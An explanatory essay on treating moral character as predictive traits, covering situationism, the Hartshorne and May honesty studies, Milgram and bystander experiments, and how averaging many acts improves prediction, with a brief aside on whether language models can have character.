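# Moral character as predictive psychological traits

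## What does it mean to treat moral character as a set of predictive traits?

Moral character is the part of a person's psychology that bears on right and wrong, such as how honest, cruel or willing to help they are. Philosophers have written about it since Plato and Aristotle, mostly to work out what a good person is like and how to become one. In the twentieth century psychologists began to measure it, and many researchers now treat it as a set of traits that help predict what a person will do. Predicting behavior in this way is different from judging people, though it uses much of the same vocabulary.

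Customers sometimes hand a hypothetical shop clerk too much money by mistake. One colleague, who has kept count, reports that she returns the extra money in 95 of 100 cases. Another says that she is a good person.

The count is the start of a *predictive profile*, a description of how likely someone is to act in given ways in given situations, without an overall judgement of good or bad. The shop's owner can use the profile to plan, and the next hundred overpayments may show that it is wrong. Calling the clerk "a good person" is a *verdict*, an overall judgement that a person or system is morally good, bad or in between. Reaching it requires deciding questions the count leaves open, such as how much honesty at the till matters compared with kindness at home, and whether a good person can pocket a stranger's money five times in a hundred. Two people could therefore agree on every number in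 the clerk's profile and still disagree about whether she is a good person. In an interview with 3:16 AM, the philosopher Christian Miller likewise lists prediction, explanation and assessment as separate reasons for caring about character. He requires only that predictions be markedly better than chance.

The view that character consists of predictive traits comes down to three claims:

1. Moral traits are real dispositions, and not just labels that observers put on people.
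2. Descriptions of those traits help to predict conduct.
3. Describing a person's traits does not require a verdict on the person.

These can fail separately. A trait can be real and still predict badly. The clerk may feel a genuine pull to give the money back every time, yet on busy days her worry about the queue is stronger. Webber (2007), in *Character, global and local*, defends roughly this view, in which traits are inner inclinations that a person may feel but not act on because another inclination is stronger. A description can also predict well with no moral trait behind it. If a manager checks every till against a camera, nearly all clerks will return the money, and "95 of 100" then mostly reflects the checks. And even if the trait is real and the forecasts are good, description and judgement can't be separated if nobody can call the clerk honest without thereby judging her.

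### Dispositions, global and local

A *disposition* is a tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way under certain conditions. Something can have a disposition without showing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* gives the example of a sugar cube, which is soluble even while dry because it would dissolve in water. Similarly, an honest clerk is still honest on a day when every customer counts their money correctly. A *moral trait* is a disposition that bears on right and wrong conduct, such as honesty or cruelty.

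People are less regular than sugar, so most writers treat the tendency as a probability. *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris 1998) describes the standard reading of virtues as dispositions in order to criticise it. On that reading, someone has a virtue if, in situations that call for it, she will act accordingly with a probability markedly above chance, so a single lapse does not show that she lacks it. Doris adds that the real test lies in situations where the conduct would be unusual for people in general. We learn almost nothing about the clerk in particular from her returning the money in 95 of 100 cases if the average clerk returns it in 94, but we learn a good deal if the average is 60.

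Stability and cross-situational consistency are easy to confuse. *Stability* means acting alike when the same kind of situation recurs. For example, a clerk returns excess change in November, as she did in March. *Cross-situational consistency* means acting alike in different kinds of situation that call for the same trait. To show consistency, the clerk would also have to record her working hours truthfully, warn a customer about a faulty kettle and own up when she breaks a display. In Doris's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) quotes, the situations may also vary widely in how far they favour the trait, so some of them have to make dishonesty tempting.

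A *global trait* appears in many kinds of situation, while a *local trait* appears in only one narrow kind. If the clerk returns every coin but pads her timesheet, she has a local trait of honesty at the till and lacks the global trait that people usually mean by "honesty". Doris, a leading defender of *situationism*, the view that features of the situation explain moral conduct better than global traits do, expects most people's traits to be local.

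It is hard to say how narrowly a local trait should be defined. Doris allows that a person might reliably help a stranger pick up dropped papers after finding a coin in a phone booth, and reliably walk past when the coin slot is empty. Webber objects that there would be far too many traits if they were defined this narrowly, since real situations differ in whether bystanders are present, how hurried the person is, what authorities demand, how well the people involved know each other, and much else. Ten such features, each either present or absent, already give 1,024 kinds of situation, and nobody could keep a record of their own conduct in all of them. Doris replies that we could still learn quite a bit about how to expect someone to behave from a reasonably complete inventory of their local traits.

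Both points seem right, and they leave the predictive view easier to defend than the idea of a broad virtue. The clerk's profile was always limited to her conduct at the till, and an owner who wants to predict that conduct does not need her to be honest everywhere. The problem arises when he uses the same figure of 95 in 100 to decide whether she should also do the accounts.

### Words that describe and judge at once

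People confuse the three claims partly because ordinary words for moral traits both describe and evaluate. Philosophers, following Bernard Williams, call such words "thick". Someone who calls an act "selfish" is normally criticising it, and is also saying that the agent put herself ahead of others to a significant degree. "Honest", "cruel" and "generous" work in a similar way. Badhwar (2013), in *Moral Character*, separates description from evaluation with an example. "Gives of his wealth freely" describes a morally neutral personality trait, while "is generous with his wealth" or "is prodigal" describes a character trait, though the man may behave the same way in each case.

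Philosophers dispute whether the separation always succeeds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, they typically hold that moral character traits have an evaluative side that cannot be removed. An argument by Philippa Foot, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, suggests an even closer connection between fact and value. Suppose a remark causes offence by indicating lack of respect. Foot thinks that anyone who accepts this seemingly plain description must also accept that the remark is rude, and calling it rude condemns it. The usual reply applies the same inference to "lewd", a word whose values many people reject. "This is an overt sexual display" would then imply that the display is lewd, and so in some way bad. But many people accept the description without condemning the display. They can grant at most that it is "lewd"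 in some neutral sense, and the same must then go for "rude". This reply is not conclusive, because refusing to use a word does not show that the word fails to apply. The entry leaves open whether "honest" is even partly evaluative.

The shop can avoid much of this by dropping the word and counting the coins, but it still has to choose what to count. Miller (2021), in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Character*, proposes that an honest person, acting in character, regularly refrains from cheating when he takes part freely and the rules are fair and appropriate, even if cheating would certainly benefit him. Psychologists can then check how many people in cheating studies meet this criterion. They cannot derive the criterion from their data, because no experiment settles which rules are fair, or whether honesty should give way to compassion in a given case.

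So "acts honestly in 95 of 100 cases" depends on a moral standard, unlike "returns excess change in 95 of 100 cases." This weakens the third claim but does not refute it. A profile that uses moral words relies on a standard for particular kinds of act, but a verdict also requires weights for the different traits and a threshold, which the clerk's 95 does not determine. Miller treats honesty as having a threshold below which a person is not honest, and he notes that personality psychologists tend to dislike such thresholds.

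Psychologists have wanted to keep judgement out of the measurement of character for about as long as they have been measuring it. Allport (1927), in *Concepts of Trait and Personality*, described character as "personality evaluated" and held that there are no moral traits until someone evaluates a person's tendencies. He worried that the same behaviour may be moral in one place or period and immoral in another, and that a test of a child's "knowledge of right and wrong" gives different results depending on whether the tester uses the code of the home, the school, the Sunday school or the club. He concluded that psychologists should leave character judgements out of their method. This approach is simpler than the modern view, but a psychologist who followed it strictly could study only truth-telling, not honesty.

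### What makes a trait a moral one

Only some dispositions are part of a person's character. A preference for coffee over tea is not, and two children can differ in how outgoing they are without differing in character. Miller mentions two ways to distinguish character traits from other dispositions.

One way to define character traits is as those for which a person can deserve praise or blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses this definition and gives the example of Chester, who badly wants to molest children but never does because there is a police station opposite the playground. On this account, he deserves blame for being someone who would do it if he could get away with it, even though he has committed no offence. The case also shows why a disposition is more than a tally of past acts, since nobody could tell from Chester's record what he would do if the police station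 closed.

The other way defines a character trait as one that is open to moral assessment, meaning that it can meet or fall short of a moral standard, whether or not the person is to blame for having it. The two tests usually pick out the same traits, but not always. Suppose a brain injury leaves a man callous. His callousness is clearly open to moral assessment, but it is far from clear that he is responsible for it. We would need to settle whether he is responsible before blaming him, but not to predict how he will treat his family.

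Psychologists have mostly drawn the boundary by looking at conduct. In *Moral Character in the Workplace*, Cohen, Panter and colleagues (2014) define moral character as an individual's characteristic patterns of thought, emotion and behaviour associated with ethical and unethical behaviour. They adapted this from David Funder and Lisa Fast's definition of personality, which also covers the psychological mechanisms behind the patterns. Their version omits the mechanisms, so even a reader who doubts that honesty is a single inner trait could accept it. They start by classing harmful acts as unethical, such as being nasty to customers or taking tools home without permission, and helpful acts as ethical, such as coaching colleagues or swapping shifts to suit them. They also asked more than 400 working adults, who agreed that the harmful acts were immoral and the helpful ones moral. This is a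 modest answer to Allport's worry about competing moral codes, since the researchers choose one code and state whose it is.

A definition based on prediction is broad, though. Cohen and colleagues exclude creativity from moral character traits because research has linked it to more dishonesty and cheating. Yet their definition also covers patterns associated with unethical behaviour, so a habit of thought that helps people excuse their own cheating would seem to qualify. They seem to rely partly on a sense of what morality is about, as well as on correlations, to decide which traits count.

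According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character*, Aristotle defines excellence of character as a settled condition of being well disposed in both feeling and action, which is much more than a tendency to behave in specific ways. He also holds that finding the right response takes practical wisdom. An example in Plato's *Republic* shows why the Greeks distrusted lists of behaviour. A speaker suggests that justice is giving back what one has borrowed, and Socrates asks about a sword whose owner has since gone mad. A just person sees that this is not the time to return it, but a rule about returning things does not supply that insight.

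Suppose two clerks both return every excess coin. One does it gladly, while the other wants to keep the money each time and resists. Aristotle calls the second clerk's condition *continence*, or self-mastery, and ranks it below virtue, so only the glad clerk could be honest in Aristotle's full sense. Cohen and colleagues also count thoughts and emotions as part of character, but they do so because these go along with conduct. If glad and reluctant clerks turned out to behave alike everywhere, even when unobserved and short of money, a researcher who cared only about prediction could stop asking about gladness. It would still matter to Aristotle, because he considers the right reasons and feelings part of being good.

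### The numbers in a profile

Researchers use four statistical terms when they test such profiles. A *correlation*, written *r*, is a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures rise and fall together. According to the handbook chapter *Moral Character* (2025), Hartshorne and May found in 1928 that the correlation between children's honesty in any two situations was only around 0.20. If half the children are honest in each situation, an *r* of 0.20 means that 60 percent of those who are honest in one are also honest in the other, compared with 40 percent of those who are dishonest in the first.

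An *odds ratio* divides one person's or group's odds by another's, where odds are the number of times something happens for each time it does not. The clerk's 95 in 100 gives odds of 19 to 1 and a colleague's 80 in 100 gives 4 to 1, so the odds ratio is 4.75. The clerk is less than 1.2 times as likely as her colleague to return the money, but the ratio is easily misread as "nearly five times as likely".

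*Reliability* is how consistent a measure's results are when it is repeated. If staff fill in an honesty questionnaire twice, a month apart, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.85, the questionnaire is fairly reliable. *Validity* is how well a measure captures what its users want to measure. If those scores correlate at only 0.05 with the money the staff actually return, the questionnaire is reliable but almost useless for predicting honesty at the till.

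Researchers now give character assessments to some computer systems as well. A *language model* is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece, which lets it answer questions and hold a conversation. *Post-training* is further training in which developers use example answers and ratings to shape how the model responds, including what it refuses to do. Whether a language model can have moral character depends on which of the two boundaries of character is used. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry assumes that only persons are morally responsible agents. If that is right, a language model has no moral character under the responsibility test, however consistently it behaves. Like the clerk's 95 of 100, a predictive profile does not depend on whether the model is morally responsible.

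## Do people act consistently across different moral situations?

In the 1920s, the American researchers Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May set out to test how honest children are in different kinds of situations. Fairchild (2006) describes their project, the Character Education Inquiry, in a doctoral thesis. For the part on deceit alone, Hartshorne and May tested 10,865 pupils for about four hours each.

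### The schoolchildren of the 1920s

Hartshorne and May gave children chances to cheat, lie and steal and recorded what they did, rather than asking them whether they were honest. In one test, pupils answered vocabulary questions and handed in their papers, which the researchers secretly copied. At a later lesson, the children got their original papers back unmarked, along with an answer key, and marked their own work while the supervisor paid no attention. The researchers then compared each paper with its copy to see which answers the child had changed.

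In another test, children had to solve a wooden block puzzle with their eyes closed. The chance of succeeding three times in a row without looking was 1 in 4,096, so a child who managed it had almost certainly peeped. To test stealing, the researchers gave each child a numbered box of puzzles with a dime inside. The dime seemed to belong to a puzzle that the class was not using, and the researchers could tell from the box numbers who had kept it. Children also had chances to cheat in athletic contests, party games and homework, and in one of the lying tests the researchers asked them whether they had cheated in the other tests.

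Children who were dishonest in one test were only somewhat more likely to be dishonest in another. *Against Moral Character Evaluations* (Vranas, 2009) gives the average correlation between the honesty tests as .26, citing page 383 of Hartshorne and May's first volume. The handbook chapter *Moral Character* gives .20. The figures may differ partly because they refer to different sets of tests, since correlations were higher between similar situations than between dissimilar ones. Even .26 is low. If half the children are honest in each test, a correlation of .26 means that 63 percent of those who are honest in one are also honest in another, compared with 60 percent for a correlation of .20.

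Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty and deceit are not unified traits. Their "doctrine of specificity" holds that a child's conduct depends on the nature of the situation, what the child has learned in similar situations, and how aware the child is of what the behaviour implies. The last two factors are facts about the child, so the doctrine allows for psychological causes of honesty. It rules out only a single general cause that the child brings to every situation, such as both the classroom and the playing field. They remarked that many boys keep separate vocabularies for Sunday school, the dinner table and the alley, and never mix them.

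Some of their other results fit the doctrine less well. They reported that deception ran in families about as strongly as eye colour, and that honesty was related to intelligence and to the social and economic background of the home. This would be surprising if nothing general about a child made a difference, although families could also pass on many separate habits. The findings on background may not hold up. Keller and Kiss (2024), in *Who Cheats*, found no consistent correlation between adolescents' background characteristics and their dishonest behaviour, and their estimates were too precise for a small sample to be the explanation. Hartshorne and May also said that they had measured deception only in the types of situation they studied.

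### Other early studies and Mischel's conclusion

Direct observation on this scale is expensive, and few researchers have repeated it. Vranas compares the Inquiry with three smaller studies by the psychologists Newcomb (1929), Dudycha (1936) and Peake (1982). The last column of the table shows how many of 100 people who score high in one situation would also score high in another, again assuming that half the group scores high in each. A figure of 50 would mean that scores in the two situations are unrelated.

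| Researchers | People observed | Conduct | Average correlation | High scorers who score high again, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartshorne and May | Thousands of schoolchildren | Honesty | .26 | 63 |
| Newcomb | 51 "problem boys" | Introversion and extraversion | .14 | 57 |
| Dudycha | 307 college students | Punctuality in six situations, such as class, breakfast and church | .19 | about 60 |
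| Peake | 63 undergraduates, over ten weeks | Conscientiousness | .08 | 54 |
| Peake | The same 63 undergraduates | Friendliness | .05 | 52 or 53 |

Only the first row is directly about moral conduct. Punctuality and conscientiousness come close, but introversion is not a moral trait. The other rows matter because they suggest that low consistency is not limited to honesty or to children. Two of the samples are small, though, and I would not read much into the difference between .05 and .14.

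These figures seem to conflict with everyday experience, since most of us can predict our friends fairly well. Vranas answers that we usually see our friends in a limited number of recurring situations, and that correlations are typically much higher when the same kind of situation recurs. On this account, people are stable within each kind of situation without being very consistent across different kinds. The distinction depends on how finely one divides situations. High correlations between cheating in arithmetic and cheating in spelling show stability if the two count as one situation, but raise the average for consistency if they count as two. Vranas chooses the coarser division, which keeps that average low.

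Even the stability of cheating over time needs checking. Keller and Kiss tested adolescents in two waves, and surprisingly few cheated both times, but this does not by itself refute stability. If 30 percent of students cheat in each wave and chance alone determines who cheats, only 9 percent would cheat in both. The share of repeat cheaters therefore means little without a comparison to such a baseline.

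In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel published *Personality and Assessment*, a critical review of research on personality traits. According to *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of Doris's *Lack of Character* (2002), Mischel argued that the usual conception of traits was "untenable" because it requires people to behave with substantial consistency, and researchers had not shown that they do. Davidson, in *The Era of Skepticism*, reports that histories of the discipline treat Mischel's book and the controversy that followed as the high point of a crisis that ran from the late 1960s to the early 1980s.

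Mischel accepted that people differ greatly, but he denied that broad traits like honesty organise those differences. In a passage that Doris quotes, he wrote that experience, genes and constitution "result in vast individual differences among people". On his view, two children can differ enormously in when and where they cheat without either being more honest overall. The textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* describes psychologists arguing for more than two decades over whether behaviour is so inconsistent that traits effectively do not exist. Readers have often attached that more extreme view to the debate, but Mischel's book does not support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his later description of the dispute, which includes the phrase "heated but futile battles".

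### Three experiments on helping and harming

Most psychologists had stopped debating this question by the 1980s. Philosophers took it up around 2000, when Gilbert Harman and John Doris used the older research to attack theories of virtue. They relied less on correlations than on a few experiments about helping and harming, because psychologists have studied helping far more than most other moral conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the figures for the three most prominent experiments.

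In 1972 the psychologists Isen and Levin left a dime in the coin return slot of a phone booth for some people to find, and left nothing for others. Each person then had a chance to help somebody pick up dropped papers. Of those who found a dime, 88 percent helped, compared with 4 percent of the rest. The study has had replication problems, so these figures deserve little weight, but many other studies of mood and helping have found a similar pattern.

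Latané and Rodin (1969) tested how people respond to an emergency. Participants heard a loud crash in the next room and a woman's scream, as if a bookcase had fallen on her, followed by cries of pain. Seventy percent of participants who were alone did something to help, compared with only 7 percent of those who sat with a stranger who did not react.

In the fifth version of Stanley Milgram's experiments on harm, a participant gave a test to a person in another room and had to deliver a stronger electric shock for each wrong answer. The shocks were fake, but participants did not know that. At 270 volts the test taker screamed in agony and demanded to be let out, and at higher levels his pleas became desperate. Under pressure from the man in charge, 80 percent of participants went at least as far as 270 volts, and 65 percent continued to the last switch, at 450 volts. In another version, two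 authority figures gave contradictory orders at 150 volts, and participants stopped at once or after one more step.

### The situationist argument

Harman and Doris's argument has two stages. Miller reconstructs the first roughly as follows:

1. If most people had the traditional virtues and vices as global traits, suitable experiments would find most people behaving in a certain way.
2. Suitable experiments do not find this.
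3. Therefore most people do not have the traditional virtues and vices as global traits.

Acting "a certain way" means more than helping often. Most people did help when they had found a dime or were alone when they heard the scream, but their helping seemed to depend on the wrong things. A compassionate person responds to how badly somebody needs help. Finding a dime does not change that need, and a stranger's silence should not outweigh cries of pain. Harman and Doris stress how slight these influences are. If it took a large bribe or a serious threat to stop people from helping, we would learn much less from the results.

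Most people's behavior in these experiments fits neither compassion nor its opposites, callousness and cruelty. A callous person would not be so ready to pick up a stranger's papers after a small piece of luck, and a cruel person would not stop giving shocks as soon as two officials disagreed.

The second stage applies the conclusion to ethics. Harman reads Aristotelian virtue ethics as presupposing that people have such traits, that they differ in them, and that these differences help explain what they do. If most people lack the traits, the theory rests on a mistaken psychology. By 2002 Doris had shifted his emphasis to a more practical complaint, that a theory built around virtues is of little use to the many people who lack them.

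The first stage is more modest than it can seem. Doris accepts that a few people may be truly compassionate or truly cruel. He also accepts stability, as well as local traits that create important differences between people. He calls it a caricature to say that situationists think situations determine conduct almost completely. He rejects cross-situational consistency and the idea that good traits tend to come with other good traits. Hartshorne and May's third volume offers some evidence on the second point. They combined each child's results into overall scores for honesty, cooperation, inhibition and persistence, and Vranas reports that the correlations between pairs of these scores ranged from only .049 to .361.

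Still, Harman and Doris hold that the experiments justify believing that most people lack the virtues, which is a stronger claim than that the evidence for virtue is missing. Harman once went further and wrote that there may be no such thing as character, a remark he has since qualified. Harman and Doris looked closely only at compassion and predicted that research on the other virtues would turn out the same way. The schoolchildren's behavior gives that prediction some support in the case of honesty.

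### Doubts about the experiments

Critics of the second premise can begin by examining the experiments one at a time. Miller questioned the dime study in 2003, before the encyclopedia entry recorded its replication problems. The prison experiment of Philip Zimbardo and colleagues, in which most of the "guards" in a simulated prison mistreated the "prisoners", has drawn heavier criticism, and some critics have called for its removal from psychology textbooks. Several philosophers also doubt that Milgram's experiments reveal much about compassion. This approach can succeed only if enough of the experiments fail. Even without the dime study and the prison experiment, critics would still have to address the experiment involving a scream in the next room, whose figures nobody in the entry disputes.

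A more general complaint is that laboratories are artificial. Participants may hold back because they assume that somebody is in charge. Philpot and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by analysing 219 security camera recordings of aggressive incidents in public places in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 percent of the incidents, which is evidence against the idea that crowds just stand and watch.

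The 90.9 percent figure shows much less about the individuals in those crowds, and it is compatible with most of them doing nothing. On average, 3.76 of the 16.29 bystanders at each incident intervened, or about 23 percent. The chance that somebody acts rises quickly with the size of a crowd. If each of 16 bystanders had only a 14 percent chance of stepping in, and each decided independently, at least one would do so about 91 percent of the time. The cameras also recorded each incident separately, so they could not show whether a man who separated two drunks would also have helped a lost child. A claim about global traits needs that kind of evidence.

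Experimenters have also found situations in which most people behave very well. Vranas cites one study in which most participants stopped a staged theft, and another in which most helped someone who had apparently been electrocuted, at the risk of being electrocuted themselves. These results are evidence against the view that people are generally callous. But they are consistent with situationism, since Doris expects the same person to act well in one setting and badly in another.

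### Whether the failures show a lack of virtue

Other critics accept the results but dispute the first premise. They suggest that a compassionate person could have acted as most participants did if another virtue outweighed compassion. That virtue might be obedience in Milgram's laboratory, or trust in the waiting room, if participants took the stranger's calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. On this view, the participants were compassionate, though their judgement may have been poor.

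The version with two authorities fits this reading quite well. Once the orders conflict, participants can no longer settle what to do by obeying, and they immediately act on compassion. But this version also fits the situationist reading, on which a small change in the situation produced a large change in conduct, so it doesn't support one reading over the other. The dime result is harder for the critics to explain, because it is not clear what virtue people would be acting on when the coin slot was empty, or why finding ten cents would stop them from acting on it.

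There is another problem for anyone who wants traits to predict conduct. If we can explain every failure to help by naming another virtue that got in the way, and still call the person compassionate, no behaviour could ever count against their compassion. Doris discusses a similar case, in which a man's shyness always keeps him from showing his friendliness. He does not deny that such a man might be friendly, but he puts the burden of proof on whoever says so, which seems fair. Defenders of the competing-virtues explanation could meet that burden by predicting which virtue will prevail in a new situation and then testing the prediction.

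The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver (2005) think instead that participants in experiments like the one with the scream are confused, and hold back because they anticipate embarrassment. Someone who bursts into the next room risks little when alone, but may look ridiculous in front of a calm stranger if nothing is wrong. Sabini and Silver add that people do not realise how powerful this fear is, which might explain why the results shock us.

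Sabini and Silver's explanation matters for the predictive view of character because it replaces a vague "power of the situation" with something inside the person. On their account, a passive stranger affects only people who care how they look to strangers. But they agree with the situationists that morally unimportant features affect how people act, so they defend dispositions but not virtues. Miller's theory of mixed traits, which have both morally good and morally bad parts, is similar.

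Latané and Darley found that participants' need for approval did not predict whether they helped or how quickly. This counts somewhat against the embarrassment account, because one would expect people with a greater need for approval to fear embarrassment more. The fear may be so common that differences in its strength hardly matter, or the questionnaire may have measured something else. If the fear is that common, Sabini and Silver's account would explain why people in general freeze, but we could not use it to predict which people will.

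Rachana Kamtekar (2004) objects to the conception of character that the experiments test. Virtue as Aristotle understood it involves judgement and feeling as well as conduct, so consistency has to be assessed by how the person herself sees each situation. A clerk might return every excess coin but say nothing when a colleague takes home food that the shop was going to throw away. An observer with a checklist would mark her as honest once and dishonest once. She may see no conflict, because she thinks the coin belongs to somebody and the food does not.

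Kamtekar's objection is strong against Hartshorne and May's correlations, because Hartshorne and May decided which acts counted as deceit, and a ten-year-old might sincerely see no similarity between correcting his own answers and taking a dime. Researchers could test this by asking people which situations they regard as alike, and then measuring consistency only across those. If Kamtekar is right, the correlations should rise. Her objection is weaker against the experiments on helping. Few people who ignored the scream would say that a woman's cries matter less when a stranger is in the room, so their conduct seems inconsistent by their own standards too.

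Probably the most common reply rejects the second stage without disputing the first. It holds that virtue ethics describes how people should be, and can be correct even if hardly anyone lives up to it. Plato and Aristotle already thought virtue rare, so defenders did not invent this idea to escape the experiments. Aristotle wrote that most people avoid wrongdoing from fear of punishment rather than from shame.

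The reply that virtue is rare defends Aristotle's ethics reasonably well, although Doris's complaint about practical relevance remains. But it concedes almost all of the case for using traits to predict behaviour. An employer choosing between twenty ordinary applicants learns nothing from being told that honesty exists but that probably none of them has it. The reply also doesn't address vices, which Harman and Doris think are just as rare.

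### What an average effect shows about individuals

The experiments bear only indirectly on consistency, though all these replies presuppose that they are relevant to it. Each participant acted once, in one version of the situation. For example, nobody used the phone booth both with and without a dime. The experiments therefore compare groups of different people, whereas consistency is a matter of how one person acts across several situations.

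We can infer something about individuals from a very large gap between groups. Suppose the two groups who heard the scream were alike, and a passive stranger never makes anyone more likely to help. Then out of every 100 people, 7 would help in both versions, 63 would help only when alone, and 30 would help in neither. By the same reasoning, the dime would change the conduct of 84 people in 100, if we could trust the figures. These results therefore support the claim that most people's helping depends on morally trivial details. But the stranger would not affect 37 people in 100, including both the most helpful people in the sample and the least helpful.

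In less extreme cases, a situation can have a strong average effect on behavior while the differences between people remain perfectly regular. Suppose four shop clerks return excess change 98, 96, 94 and 92 times in 100 when the manager is nearby, and 70, 60, 50 and 40 times when she is away. Her presence raises the average from 55 to 95, but the clerks stay in the same order and the correlation between the two settings is exactly 1. Conversely, if the average were 55 in both settings but the clerks changed places at random, the situation would have no average effect and the correlation would be around zero.

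Experiments like Milgram's therefore measure how much a situation changes people's behavior in general, while correlational studies like Hartshorne and May's measure whether people keep the same rank relative to one another across situations. A global trait in Doris's sense requires more than a stable rank. The clerk who returns the money 40 times in 100 when the manager is away falls short of Doris's "markedly above chance", however stable the ranking. But the ranking would still be very useful to an owner deciding whom to leave in charge of the till.

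Different people act differently in the same situation. In Milgram's fifth version, 35 percent of participants refused to go to the last switch, under the same pressure as those who obeyed. Time's *Cheater Children* reports that in an early test by May of 245 pupils at a Manhattan public school, 3 percent cheated even while teachers watched so closely that cheating was practically impossible.

Predicting who those few will be is harder. Besides need for approval, Latané and Darley tested alienation, authoritarianism, acceptance of social responsibility and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others), and none predicted helping. A review of obedience research by Thomas Blass (1991), which Vranas cites, found that personality can predict who obeys, but some findings were contradictory or weak. These failures could mean that the differences between people in such situations are mostly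 noise, or that researchers measured the wrong traits.

The effects of situations look smaller when expressed on the same scale as traits. Funder and Ozer (1983) calculated that in Milgram's experiments the correlation between obedience and how close the experimenter stood was .36. They argued that the famous situational effects are about as large as typical correlations in personality research, which run up to about .40. Vranas replies that the consistency studies found averages well below .40, and the table above supports him. Both can be right, because a broad questionnaire may predict an act better than another single act does.

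More recently, Markowitz (2021) found that personality and situation both predicted dishonesty, and that the effect of personality varied by situation, a result that also held in separate public data on 5,757 people. According to *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, traits have little influence on what people do at a given moment but predict their typical conduct over long periods very well. Isen and Levin, Latané and Rodin, and Milgram each observed their participants on a single occasion, so they did not measure typical conduct over time.

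## Does averaging over many occasions make moral conduct predictable?

A clerk who keeps an overpayment on Tuesday may have been tired, flustered by a queue or annoyed with the customer, so her lapse is weak evidence of how honest she usually is. In 1979 the psychologist Seymour Epstein argued, in reply to Mischel, that a single act is a noisy measure of a person, so two single acts will correlate weakly even if people differ in stable ways. Over many acts, the accidents that push the clerk towards keeping the money tend to cancel those that push her towards returning it, so the average mostly reflects what she is like.

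In a passage that Vranas quotes, Epstein compared a single act to a single question on an intelligence test. Answers to any two questions may be only loosely related, but psychologists judge the test by its total score. Westra's *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* makes a similar point about extraversion. Even a very extraverted person will do some strikingly introverted things during a week, but their average level of extraversion can still be high and stable over time.

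Epstein wrote that behaviour is often so specific to its situation that findings from single observations tend not to hold up, and he recommended averaging over situations, occasions or both. He also warned that averaging the wrong things together loses information and can make a measure less valid. For example, one clerk might be honest at the till but pad her timesheet, while another does the reverse. Their average honesty could be identical, so an owner who saw only the averages would not know which of them to put on the till.

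### From one act to an average

The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910, gives the size of the effect. Suppose researchers average *n* acts by each person, average *n* other acts by the same people, and correlate the two sets of averages. The result is

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here *r* is the correlation between any two single acts, *n* is the number of acts in each average, and *R* is the correlation between the averages.

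If single acts correlate at *r* = .25, which is close to the average correlation between Hartshorne and May's honesty tests, then two averages of 25 acts each correlate at *R* = 6.25/7, or about .89. Someone who watches each clerk handle 25 overpayments can therefore rank the clerks in nearly the same order as their next 25 would.

### Predicting the next act

Averaging is less useful to an owner who wants to predict what a clerk will do tonight. The average of 25 acts correlates only about .47 with one new act, and more observations cannot raise that correlation above .50.

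The derivation of these figures puts every act on a scale where the average score is 0 and the variance, a measure of how much people differ, is 1. On this scale, the covariance of two acts, a measure of how far they vary together, equals their correlation *r*.

1. The new act has covariance *r* with each of the *n* old acts, so it also has covariance *r* with their average.
2. The sum of the old acts has variance n + n(n − 1)r, because each act contributes 1 and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different acts contributes *r*. Averaging divides the variance by n², which leaves (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.
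3. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, which are the square roots of the variances. The new act's standard deviation is 1, so the correlation is r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r).

For an *r* of .25 and 25 acts, this gives 1.25 divided by 2.65, or about .47. When *n* is very large, 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* is almost the same as *nr*, so the expression approaches √*r*, which is .50 here.

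| Acts in the record | Correlation with the average of as many other acts | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .25 | .25 |
| 5 | .63 | .40 |
| 25 | .89 | .47 |
| 100 | .97 | .49 |
| No limit | approaches 1 | approaches .50 |

Observing a clerk on more occasions gives a better estimate of how often she acts honestly, but it doesn't remove the chance variation in any single act. Suppose half of a chain's clerks return an overpayment 75 times in 100 and the other half 25 times in 100, with chance deciding each case. The correlation between two acts by the same clerk is then .25. After seeing a clerk handle 25 overpayments, the owner will almost always know which kind she is, and over the next 200 he can expect about 150 returns from the first kind and 50 from the second. But if he bets that one of the better clerks will return tonight's overpayment, he will lose one time in four,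 however long he has watched her.

A trait can predict a person's conduct over a year well but their conduct on a particular night poorly. Situationists can reply that people often care most about a single critical act. A parent choosing a babysitter worries about the one evening when something goes wrong, and a bookkeeper could ruin a firm by forging one invoice. Vranas argues against Epstein that if single acts correlate with each other at *r* = .16, even an endless record of conduct would correlate only .40 with a single act.

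This is correct, but how much it matters depends on how many decisions someone has to make. If the chain fills 100 evening shifts with its better clerks, and each shift brings one overpayment, it can expect 75 returns instead of 25, without knowing which evenings will go badly. The parent has only one evening and can't spread the risk, but a babysitter who does the right thing three times in four is still a much better choice than one who does it one time in four.

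Vranas also cites Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett's argument that average correlations of almost .20 hardly improve our predictions of behaviour. That seems fair if we are predicting one act from one other act. But if single acts correlate at .20, a long record of a person's acts can correlate up to .45 with their next act, and far more with the average of their next hundred.

### Familiar settings and new ones

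All of these figures depend on the Spearman-Brown formula, which requires every pair of acts to have the same correlation, whether both acts come from the same average or one comes from each. It also requires people to vary by the same amount in each act.

Vranas describes a case in which the assumption fails. Suppose one average covers children's honesty at school and the other covers their honesty at parties. Two acts at school, or two at parties, correlate at .3, but an act at school and an act at a party correlate at only .1. The more general formula puts the correlation between settings on top of the fraction and the correlation within a setting on the bottom:

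R = n × r(between) / (1 + (n − 1) × r(within))

With 25 acts in each setting, *R* is about .30. Adding more acts can never raise it above one third (.1 divided by .3). By the same steps as before, even an unlimited record of a child's conduct at school would correlate only about .18 with a single act at a party.

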